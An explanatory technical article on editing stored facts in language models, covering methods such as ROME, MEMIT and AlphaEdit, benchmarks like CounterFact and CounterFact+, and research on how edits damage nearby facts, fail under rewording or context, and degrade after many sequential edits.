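# Whether edits to a language model's stored facts survive distracting context and inference from related facts

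## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. In the process, the weights come to hold many facts. Given the words "The Louvre is in the city of", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". A language model has no single entry for this fact that someone could find and overwrite, as they could in a database, and retraining a large model from scratch to correct one fact would be far too expensive. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is the attempt to change what a trained model answers about one fact, or a chosen set of facts, while leaving everything else unchanged.

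Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) gave an early formal definition of the task in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. Given a model that stores a collection of facts F, the aim is to replace a subset S with a new set M while keeping the rest of F. For example, when another runner breaks the marathon record, the edited model should name the new record holder without making new mistakes about anything else. This is hard because each fact depends on many weights, which also affect many other facts.

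### The fact as a triple

Researchers usually write a fact as (s, r, o), where s is the subject, r the relation and o the object, as in (Louvre, is in the city of, Paris). An edit keeps s and r but replaces o with a new object, o′, so this example could become (Louvre, is in the city of, Rome). To query the model, a tester turns s and r into a prompt, p(s, r), and checks which object the model gives.

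The move to Rome is a deliberately false example from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023). A model is unlikely to have learned this falsehood in training, so if it answers "Rome", the answer probably comes from the edit. With a true correction, the source would be less clear, because the model may have already learned the right answer before the edit.

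Triples have a direction. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. By the same reasoning, an edit that places the Louvre in Rome may not change how the model completes "The most famous museum in Rome is". The notation also leaves out many of a model's abilities, such as arithmetic and carrying out procedures. It describes what a tester asks for, and the weights may not store facts in anything like that form.

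### Ways to make the change

The easiest way to edit a fact is in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt before the question, as in "Imagine that the Louvre was in Rome. The Louvre is in the city of". Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) used a similar "Imagine that" sentence in *TAXI*. A fuller version, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), adds worked examples that show the model how to treat the new fact. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes in-context editing as joining an editing prompt to the query. The edit lasts only as long as the new fact stays in the prompt, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Editing Large Language Models* that IKE did poorly at leaving unrelated answers unchanged. In-context editing is still a useful comparison because it shows what a model does with a fact it has just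 been told.

Constrained fine-tuning does change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of texts, in this case texts that assert the new fact. Left to itself it overshoots: Zhu and colleagues found that it gave high accuracy on the changed facts and almost none on the rest. Their remedy was to minimise the training loss on the new facts subject to

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and δ for the greatest distance that the weights may move. With a very small δ the edit hardly takes, and with a very large one the constraint does nothing. Ideally the constraint would limit the added loss on every unchanged fact, but checking that is expensive, and distance serves as a stand-in. It is a rough one, since a short move in the wrong direction can still do damage. A later relative, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on many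 generated documents that treat the chosen claim as true.

Locate-and-edit methods look for the weights that matter most for recalling a fact, then directly calculate a change to them. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and their colleagues, inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), inserts thousands at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes MEMIT's calculation to better protect old facts. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists other families of methods, including auxiliary networks that learn to predict weight changes and external memories that intercept a question whenever a stored edit applies to it.

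Unlearning is the related task of removing a fact. The same techniques can serve both tasks, and Zhu and colleagues suggested using their method to overwrite memorised private information. An edit supplies a new object that a tester can check for, but unlearning succeeds only if the old answer no longer comes out, however a questioner tries to get it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" but retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The lost fact can be inferred from these two. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard, deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can deduce the removed fact from those that remain.

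### Inside a locate-and-edit update

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time, adds its own output.

To find where a fact enters the model's computation, Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing for ROME. They ran the model three times on the same prompt, first normally, then with noise added to the subject's tokens so that it usually got the answer wrong. In the third run they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered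 the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore chose to edit a middle-layer MLP.

The averages hide variation between prompts. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few prompts in one old model, but they cast doubt on the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer.

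The update treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The vector that enters W is the key, k, and the vector that leaves is the value, v = Wk. On this view, training has set W so that the key for "Louvre" produces a value that later layers can turn into "Paris", and the same W does this for all the other subjects. To change the answer, an editor finds the Louvre's key, works out a new value, and adjusts W so that it maps that key to the new value.

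ROME finds the key by running the model on short random texts that end in "Louvre" and averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. The model processes text from left to right, so in a sentence that opens with "The Louvre", it computes this vector before it processes the relation. The key is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the museum's city or its paintings, although Fang and colleagues describe keys as encoding subject and relation together. The new value has to work for every such sentence.

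The editor searches for the new value, v′, without changing the model's weights. It replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, then adjusts the vector in many small steps by gradient descent until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after "The Louvre is in the city of". During the search, the editor puts random texts before the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on one context. A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model completes "The Louvre is a", so that the model still describes the Louvre as a museum.

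ROME then alters W by the smallest disturbance to other stored pairs that makes the new pair hold exactly. MEMIT gives up the exactness. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two: ROME treats the new fact as an equality that the weights must satisfy, while MEMIT treats it as an error to make small, and so can handle a large batch in one calculation. In the form that Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) use in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, with slightly different letters, MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

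‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the original matrix and Δ the change to it, so W + Δ is the edited matrix.
- K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, one per column. One column belongs to the Louvre.
- V₁ holds the new values in the same order. The Louvre's column is the vector that leads to "Rome".
- K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve, and WK₀ the values that the original matrix gives for them.
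- λ is a number that sets how much preservation counts against the edit.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries, a measure of total error.

The first term is for the edit. It falls to zero when every edited key brings out its new value. The second is for everything else, and it falls to zero when the old keys bring out what they always did. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one line:

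Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here R = V₁ − WK₁ is the difference between the values the editor wants and those W now gives, and the raised T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. C₀ summarises the old keys. Nobody has a list of all the facts in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ by averaging kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary inputs and multiplying by λ, typically 15,000. The inverse makes the change smaller along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The second term therefore protects keys that are typical of the sample, rather than any particular fact about the Eiffel Tower or another subject.

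MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-weight model GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should produce for the Louvre. Then it edits the layers from lowest to highest, dividing the remaining difference between the current vector and the target equally among the layers still to be edited. It recomputes the keys at each layer because changing one layer alters the inputs to those above it. Ten thousand edits took about seven and a half hours.

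AlphaEdit replaces the trade-off between the two terms with a restriction on the change. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix P, built so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ for any Δ, so the preservation term is no longer needed. New terms keep the change small and protect earlier edits. K₀ comes from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and in practice almost no direction is completely unused by so many keys. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. As a result, the guarantee is approximate and covers only the sampled keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original editing scores on the original models. They also found that the advantage carried over unevenly to newer models, and that performance held up to 3,000 successive edits but declined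 after about 5,000.

These methods may not change a fact in the way training would have stored it. Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born. In the unedited model, "South", for South Africa, became the leading candidate only at layer 42. After a ROME edit to Germany at layer 17, "Germany" led from layer 24. This is a single case, but it suggests that the edit pushes the model strongly towards a word early on, whereas the original fact emerged late.

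### Four measures of an edit

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt that the edit used. For the Louvre the test is "The Louvre is in the city of", and "Rome" passes. Two scoring rules are in use. Meng and colleagues, in both the ROME and the MEMIT papers, compare two probabilities on their counterfactual edits and count a success when

P(o′ | p(s, r)) > P(o | p(s, r))

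that is, when "Rome" is likelier than "Paris" after the prompt. Yao and colleagues ask for more: the new object must be the model's top answer. The comparison is lenient, since some third city could outrank both, and Meng and colleagues report that GPT-J passed it on 15.2% of false facts before any edit at all.

Generalization is how often the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, for example as "Which city should a tourist visit to see the Louvre?" The scoring is the same as in the first test. An edit that passes the first test but fails this one has tied "Rome" only to the original wording. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, such as which country the Louvre is in.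 The narrow sense is better because a model can answer "Rome" to every paraphrase and still place the Louvre in France.

Specificity is the extent to which an edit leaves other facts unchanged. Many papers call it locality, though Benz and colleagues use that word for the confinement of an edit to few weights. Yao and colleagues define specificity as the share of unrelated questions on which the edited and unedited models give the same answer. The common test is narrower and harder, using neighbourhood prompts about another subject that shares the edited fact's relation and original object. The Eiffel Tower is also in Paris, so a tester gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and counts a success when "Paris" is still likelier than "Rome".

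These prompts reveal when an edit has made the model answer "Rome" to every similar prompt, but they can miss stranger effects. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that mentioning the Louvre led the edited model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and also raised the score of "Vatican". AlphaEdit's algebraic protection of other facts does not fully prevent side effects either. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to the eight-billion-weight model LLaMA3, the share of neighbourhood prompts that passed fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in the original experiment, and Suresh and Hariharan got 69.0%. MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%.

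Context robustness is how well the new answer holds when other text comes before the question. The tester gives the model some text x followed by p(s, r) and scores the answer as for efficacy. With the Louvre, x might be "We spent the morning walking along the Seine", followed by "The Louvre is in the city of", and the model still passes if it answers "Rome". Park and colleagues built such a test because people seldom ask a model a question without earlier text, and because words tied to the old object tend to make the model give the old object again. ROME and MEMIT put other texts before the prompt when they search for the new value, but those texts have little to do with the fact and don't make "Paris" more likely.

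### Two roles for the members of a class

The Eiffel Tower example above shows the first role of class members, which is to serve as facts that an edit should leave unchanged. The tower and the Louvre both belong to the class of things in Paris, but a good edit to the Louvre's location doesn't change the tower's. Specificity scores measure whether an edit leaves such facts unchanged.

Their second role is as premises. People who learn something about a class apply it to the members, which psychologists call property inheritance, and they also guess at one member from what they know of others. If a model does the same, it can use facts about the class and its members to infer an answer that an editor has changed or removed. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested four models with invented properties,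 so the models could not answer from memory. For example, they asked whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are daxable. The models answered in line with class membership on 79 to 90% of pairs, where chance is 50%. They were also more likely to say yes when the two things were similar, so they extended a property more readily to a typical member of a class than to an unusual one. These tests stated the premise in the prompt. It is harder to determine whether a model draws the same inference when the premises are only in its weights.

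Some related knowledge should change with an edit, so not every such change is damage. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Similarly, Powell and colleagues argue that if an edit turns a pitbull into a cat, the pitbull should gain the properties that cats have and dogs lack, and keep those that the two share. But an edit can also change details that don't follow from it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes text from a model edited with MEMIT to place the Louvre in Rome. In one passage, a Pope Hadrian founds the museum in 1108. The unedited model had also invented a founder, in Paris, so the edit replaced one fiction with another that suited the new city.

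When an edit removes a fact, the model may still be able to infer it from related facts. This risk depends on how uniformly the property holds across the class. The locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Musée d'Orsay are poor evidence that the Louvre is in Paris, since museums are found in many cities. Inference is much easier when every member of the class has the property. Suppose someone removes the fact that corgis have four legs, but the model still stores the facts that corgis are dogs and that dogs have four legs. The model can infer the removed fact in one step, yet a specificity test would count both surviving facts as successes. Removing the rule about dogs as well would prevent that inference, but the model would then lose the same fact about every other breed.

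## Benchmark tests of rewordings and nearby facts

Most published scores for generalization and specificity come from two collections of test prompts, CounterFact and zsRE. Each pairs a fact to edit with rewordings of that fact and with other facts that the edit should leave unchanged. The collections differ in which other facts they include and in how testers score the answers, and both differences greatly affect the results.

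### CounterFact and zsRE

Meng and colleagues released CounterFact alongside ROME. It contains 21,919 false statements to which a model assigns a low probability before the edit. One record, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reprint, changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. One of its two paraphrase prompts puts an unrelated sentence about two people called Shayna and Yossel before the words "Danielle Darrieux, a native". A paraphrase score on CounterFact therefore tests new wording together with a little irrelevant context.

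The same record has ten neighbourhood prompts about the mother tongue of other native French speakers, including Léon Blum, Montesquieu and François Bayrou. Meng and colleagues picked the wording of each prompt at random.

zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering collection that editing researchers adopted. Its edits need not be false, and its rewordings are paraphrased questions. For specificity, the tester asks something on an unrelated topic, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and expects a fixed answer, "Hugo Weaving". Nothing ties that question to the edited fact, so zsRE has no neighbourhood prompts in the strict sense. An edit that harmed only its closest neighbours could get a perfect specificity score.

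On CounterFact, testers compare the probabilities of the old and new objects. zsRE usually has no second object to compare, so they use teacher forcing. They feed the model the question together with the correct answer and check at each position whether the model's most probable next token matches the answer. A model that gets the first token wrong still receives the right one before it predicts the second. It can therefore score points without any information about the question's subject, because "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts".

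### Scores when the model writes its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this help raises scores. They tested six editing methods on three models, making one edit at a time, and scored each edit in two ways. The first score followed the usual rules. For the second, the model read task instructions and a question, then wrote its own answer, which another language model judged. On zsRE, average efficacy fell from 95.6% on the first score to 43.8% on the second, and the average for rewordings fell from 79.2% to 40.0%. On CounterFact, efficacy fell from 96.5% to 55.7% and the average for rewordings from 40.5% to 28.3%. Methods that keep edits in an added memory lowered the averages on the second score. One of them, GRACE, never reached 4% efficacy, while ROME on Llama 3 8B kept 82.0% on zsRE and 87.7% on CounterFact.

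Yang and colleagues then varied the rules separately on 3,000 questions from QAEdit, which they drew from ordinary question-answering data. Their comparisons for ROME on Llama 3 8B can be put in sequence, starting from 98.5% efficacy under the usual rules. Adding task instructions before the question lowered this to 93.0%, and having the model continue from its own tokens lowered it to 85.1%. With a judge that gave no credit for partly correct answers, it was 78.3%. The largest drop, to 55.6%, came when the model also had to decide where to stop. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating the name. Such repetition is a fault of fluency more than of memory, so although 98.5% overstates what the edit achieved, 55.6% probably understates it.

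The scoring rule matters even more for rewordings. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted a paraphrase prompt as passed if the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. ROME passed 99.5% of prompts on Llama 3 8B by that rule. It scored 42.2% on the same model when Yang and colleagues checked whether the model's output tokens matched the new object. The two groups used different samples of facts, but that can hardly explain a 57-point gap. After most edits, the new object seems to be more probable than the old one under a new wording without being the model's first choice.

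Some wordings are also harder than others. In *MULFE*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J with short passages of news or encyclopaedia text and sorted their questions by how much they differed from the original wording. After full fine-tuning, the model completed fragments of the passage correctly 76% of the time but answered only 53% of the paraphrased questions correctly. With the passage in the prompt and no edit, the figures were 85% and 70%. Part of the drop therefore comes from the paraphrased questions being harder, and the rest from how the edit stored the passage.

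Rewordings cause the most trouble when an editor changes several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. ROME-style methods use nearly the same key for every fact about the company, and one key cannot retrieve two values. MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, searches instead for a single value that serves all the new facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) found that models edited this way recalled the facts in the edit's original wording but often failed when the same query was phrased as an instruction. Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.5% of instruction-style queries correctly after editing with MEMIT and 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge, compared with 26.0% before editing. On paraphrased instructions, the model edited with MEMIT scored 44.7%, only six points above the unedited model on the same queries.

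Their explanation is geometric. They measured how much random noise could be added to the new value before the model lost the answer. The limit was about 92.9 for an isolated edit and 23.3 for a merged one, since a value that must satisfy several facts at once can change less before it fails. In a question, different words come before the subject, which shifts the key slightly. The edited matrix turned that shift into a change in the value of about 26.1, just over the merged edit's limit. They blame C₀, the summary of old keys in MEMIT's formula, because its inverse stretches differences along directions that ordinary text seldom uses. When they replaced C₀ with the identity matrix, the change fell to 17.4. Their full method, RoSE, also searches for the value over many phrasings. It raised the instruction score to 86.7%, while specificity stayed within a point of the other methods. The measurements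 do not show that failure is as inevitable as the paper claims, because the limit comes from random noise and a rewording pushes the value in one particular direction. Still, the repair works, and C₀, a term meant to protect other facts, was weakening the edit.

### CounterFact+

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspected that this omission hid most of the damage, since an edit made with ROME acts through the subject's tokens. In 2023 they built CounterFact+, which differs from CounterFact only in placing the edit, stated as a sentence, before every neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model gets "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French". They called the benchmark dynamic because its test prompts depend on the edit being tested.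 In CHED, a benchmark by Park and colleagues, the question instead concerns the edited fact itself, and the added text favours the old object.

They used two main measures. Write P for the probabilities that the unedited model gives and P\* for those of the edited model, and let n be a neighbourhood prompt. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts for which

P\*(o | n) > P\*(o′ | n)

so Montesquieu counts as a success if "French" is still likelier than "English". This takes account of only two words. An edit that made the model answer "Vatican" to everything could leave their order intact. The other measure, neighbourhood KL divergence, covers the whole vocabulary:

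NKL = Σ P(w | n) log [ P(w | n) / P\*(w | n) ]

The sum runs over every token w that could come next. It is zero when the edited and unedited models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

They made one edit at a time with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, on GPT-2 models and on GPT-J. The neighbourhood scores for the two larger models were:

| | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
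|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The row for the unedited model is a baseline for the others. On GPT-J, its score fell from 0.83 to 0.63 even though none of its facts had been changed. Language models tend to repeat words they have just received, and the added sentence ends in "English". Any model would do worse on these prompts, so a low score on CounterFact+ is not by itself a sign of a bad edit. For example, constrained fine-tuning dropped 25 points, from 0.79 to 0.54, but the unedited model dropped 20 on the same prompts.

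The fair comparison is between edited and unedited models within each benchmark. On CounterFact, ROME and constrained fine-tuning each scored 4 points below the unedited GPT-J, and MEMIT scored 1 point below. On CounterFact+, the gaps were 30 points for ROME, 23 for MEMIT and 9 for constrained fine-tuning. Subtracting scores assumes that the effects of the repeated word and the edit add up, which may not be quite right, but gaps this large do not depend on that assumption being exact. Constrained fine-tuning had the smallest gap on CounterFact+, though it does worse than ROME and MEMIT on rewordings.

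The KL measure already includes this control because it compares the two models on the same prompt, including the added sentence. On GPT-J, the added sentence raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and more than tenfold for MEMIT, but only by about 60% for constrained fine-tuning. The results from both measures therefore agree. The experiment cannot show which part of the added sentence causes the harm, since the sentence contains both the edited subject and the new object.

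Wang, Tang and colleagues later repeated the test on 1,683 facts and added a relation task that separates the effect of mentioning the edited subject from the effect of mentioning the new object. The prompt in this task mentions the subject but not the new object, and it asks about something else, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is" after an edit that moves the tower to New York. GPT-J preferred the right answer to the new object 79.7% of the time before editing and 11.9% of the time after a ROME edit, so mentioning the subject is enough to make the edited model favor the new object.

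Their repeat of CounterFact+ also included a newer model and a larger one, and editing lowered the scores of both. Llama 3 8B scored 64.3% unedited, 52.2% after editing with ROME and 30.6% with MEMIT. The 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX scored 58.3% unedited, 16.2% with MEMIT and 8.8% with ROME. Which method does worse therefore varies by model. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen slight signs of improvement with size up to GPT-J, but the GPT-NeoX results give no sign that this continues in larger models.

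### Why nearby facts suffer

Results on the relation task suggest that the problem lies in attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information it takes from that token. ROME changes an MLP so that the representation at the subject's last token strongly favours the new object. If heads in later layers give that token too much weight, it pushes the final prediction towards the new object whatever the question was. Wang and colleagues call this attention drift.

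To locate the problem, they copied internal outputs from an edited GPT-J into the unedited model, six layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. The full edit lowered it by 5.26 percentage points on CounterFact+ prompts. Copying MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, as one would expect. Copying attention outputs from later layers, which the edit had not changed, lowered it by up to 3.74 points. They then replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. The new object's probability fell by 54.0% on one of their two tasks and by 89.6% on the other. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation of about 0.5 they also report between the drift in a model's attention and the probability of the wrong answer.

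Their remedy, SADR (selective attention drift restriction), adds a term to the search for the new value. The ordinary search minimises a loss L(v) that rewards the new answer. SADR minimises

L(v) + γ Σ KL( W ‖ W\* )

where W and W\* are a head's attention weights before and after the edit and γ sets the strength of the restriction. The sum includes only those heads that now give the subject's last token more weight than any head in the same layer gave it before. With SADR, ROME's score on the CounterFact+ test rose from 30.4% to 49.4% on GPT-J, where the unedited model scored 62.0%. Its paraphrase score fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. On the relation task it rose only from 11.9% to 27.8%, still far below the unedited model. Restricting all heads instead of the selected ones gave worse results. Drift therefore accounts for a good part of the damage, but much of it remains after the repair.

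Attention drift explains failures that occur when the edited subject appears in the text. Neighbourhood prompts can also fail when the subject is absent, especially after many edits, and two other lines of work offer explanations.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues, in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, studied individual MLP neurons in small GPT-2 models. They added noise to the whole prompt, restored one neuron at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. For any given fact, about 1% of neurons made a marked difference, and facts with the same relation largely shared them. In GPT-2 small, the most common such neuron for a relation appeared in 99.4% of the facts with that relation. Similar relations, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared neurons. Editing these neurons to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue therefore also changes neurons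 involved in recalling Montesquieu's.

This result may have another explanation. With noise on the whole prompt, the model loses the relation as well as the subject, so a neuron that merely signals "the answer is a language" would look important for every fact about mother tongues, even if it stored nothing about who spoke what. The practical lesson for editing is much the same either way. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected neurons and, at the same time, trained the model to keep its answers about other subjects with the same relation. On GPT-2 XL, specificity was 79.4%, against 30.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.4% for constrained fine-tuning. This is close to ROME's 80.5%, though results on rewordings were somewhat weaker. Because the method changes both the choice of neurons and the training data, these scores do not show how much each change contributed.

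Damage from an edit can also spread through the model's internal arrangement of related entities. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three separate circular orders. Each fact had a form such as "the entity two places clockwise from this one". After training, the model's internal vectors for the entities lay on a ring that matched the order, and the model could work out combinations of steps that were absent from its training data. The researchers then used ROME to replace one correct neighbour with an entity one to four places away from it.

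To measure the effect, they took D, the table of distances between the internal vectors of every pair of entities, and compared it before and after the edit:

R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

R is zero if no distance changes. It averaged 1.8 for edits of one place and 27.9 for edits of four places. Accuracy fell as R rose. On a circular order that the edit did not concern, the model lost 1.9 points after an edit of one place, 66.7 after two and about 75 after three or four. Edits that corrected real mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average, and R accounted for about 90% of the variation in that loss.

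A single edit does far less damage to a full-sized language model, lowering its neighbourhood score on CounterFact by only a few points. A two-layer model with 2,048 entities has little spare capacity. Moving an answer further around the ring also makes the new fact contradict all the others more, so contradiction and distortion increase together, and Nishi and colleagues do not claim to have proved which causes the loss. They did find the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits to facts such as which month comes eight months after January, moving each answer back by one, two or three months. The further they moved the answers, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. Most CounterFact relations do not form such a regular shape, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies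 to edits such as changing a person's mother tongue.

### Do specificity scores measure specificity?

All of these comparisons assume that the model had stored the nearby fact before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. They took 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE, let the unedited Llama 3 8B answer them freely, and had another language model judge whether each answer agreed with the data set. Only about 33% of the answers agreed, compared with 51% for CounterFact. On the remaining items, the benchmark tests whether an edit preserved an answer that the model did not give before the edit.

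The zsRE scores barely reflect whether Llama 3's own answers agreed with the data set. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on questions where they agreed and 37.6% where they disagreed. Almost all the credit came from predicting later tokens when given the earlier ones, and almost all the losses came from phrasing, since the model produced the exact expected string for only 0.5% of the facts on which it agreed with the data set. The CounterFact comparison has the opposite weakness of being too lenient. Where Llama 3's own answer disagreed with the data set, the model still ranked the listed object above the counterfactual one 81.2% of the time.

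*MULFE* had dealt with the mismatch two years earlier. For each model, Wang and colleagues chose only specificity questions that it already answered correctly, so every model scored 100% before editing. They still marked each answer only as right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one, without using the data set's answers. They measure KL divergence, as in the 2023 work, and the overlap between the k most likely next tokens before and after the edit. To test whether these measures respond to damage, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight on preserving old facts, over a ten-thousandfold range. The CounterFact comparison stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of prompts on which the most likely next token was unchanged ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. On zsRE, the old measure moved in the wrong direction at the standard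 λ, rising from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% after, although editing had changed the most likely next token on more than half the questions.

They also ranked ten editing methods on each data set and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was −0.09 with the usual measures (the comparison on CounterFact and teacher forcing on zsRE) and 0.97 with the most likely next token. AlphaEdit, for example, equals MEMIT on CounterFact and beats it on zsRE by the usual measures, but judged by the most likely next token it preserves less on both CounterFact (71.2% against 76.8%) and zsRE (32.6% against 46.0%). Each test applied 2,000 edits in a single batch, whereas AlphaEdit's designers intended it for edits made in succession, so the result qualifies their claims without refuting them.

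The case against the old measures is stronger than the case for the new ones. The new measures were judged mainly by how closely they tracked the change an edit makes to a layer's output for old keys. Any measure of change in the model's final output is likely to track that closely, whether or not the change does harm. If an edited model begins its answer with "Hugo" where it used to begin with "The actor", the most likely next token has changed even though the fact has survived. This probably happened often on zsRE, where exact matches rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after the edits, which suggests that the model had picked up the data set's terse style. A method that hardly edits the model also scores very well on the new measures. WISE left the most likely token unchanged on 97.7% of CounterFact prompts, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded. The new measures are best read as an upper limit on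 the damage, and always alongside efficacy.

### A thousand edits and the use of evidence

A deployed model would need continual corrections, and successive edits can cause damage that does not appear after a single edit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and let the models write their own answers, average efficacy on QAEdit was about 9%. ROME and MEMIT scored near zero on both efficacy and specificity. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, but no method they tested in batches reached 30% at 1,000 edits.

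The usual measures can miss failure on that scale. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) ran 1,000 successive edits with five pairings of model and method, mostly at published settings. In three of the five, the model fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, while efficacy stayed at 100% and neighbourhood scores looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B. Suresh and Hariharan had found that AlphaEdit still worked after up to 3,000 edits, but they tested other models, and Anand estimated the statistics of old keys from a smaller sample than usual.

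Anand's main question was about models that seem to come through intact. In use, a model often answers with retrieved documents in its prompt, and when a document contradicts what it remembers, it must favour one or the other. Anand measured that choice on facts that no edit had touched. For a question q and a passage c,

M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

where y_mem is the answer the unedited model gives from memory and y_alt is a competing answer. A positive M means that the model leans towards the competitor. Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others gave the competing answer as a genuine update, as a plain falsehood, or as a falsehood with claims of authority attached. The main results cover 174 facts that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly and with confidence, none of which shared a subject with the edits.

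Editing raised M for some facts and lowered it for others, so the average was a poor guide to its effect. The spread of M across facts did change. Before editing, some of the model's stored facts were hard to override and others were easy to override. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices instead of the full weights, the spread under plainly false passages was 36% smaller, and the MMLU score was unchanged at 0.6275. MEMIT shrank the spread by 38% and lowered MMLU to 0.6050. Random changes of the same size as the LoRA edits, in the same layers, shrank the spread by 2%.

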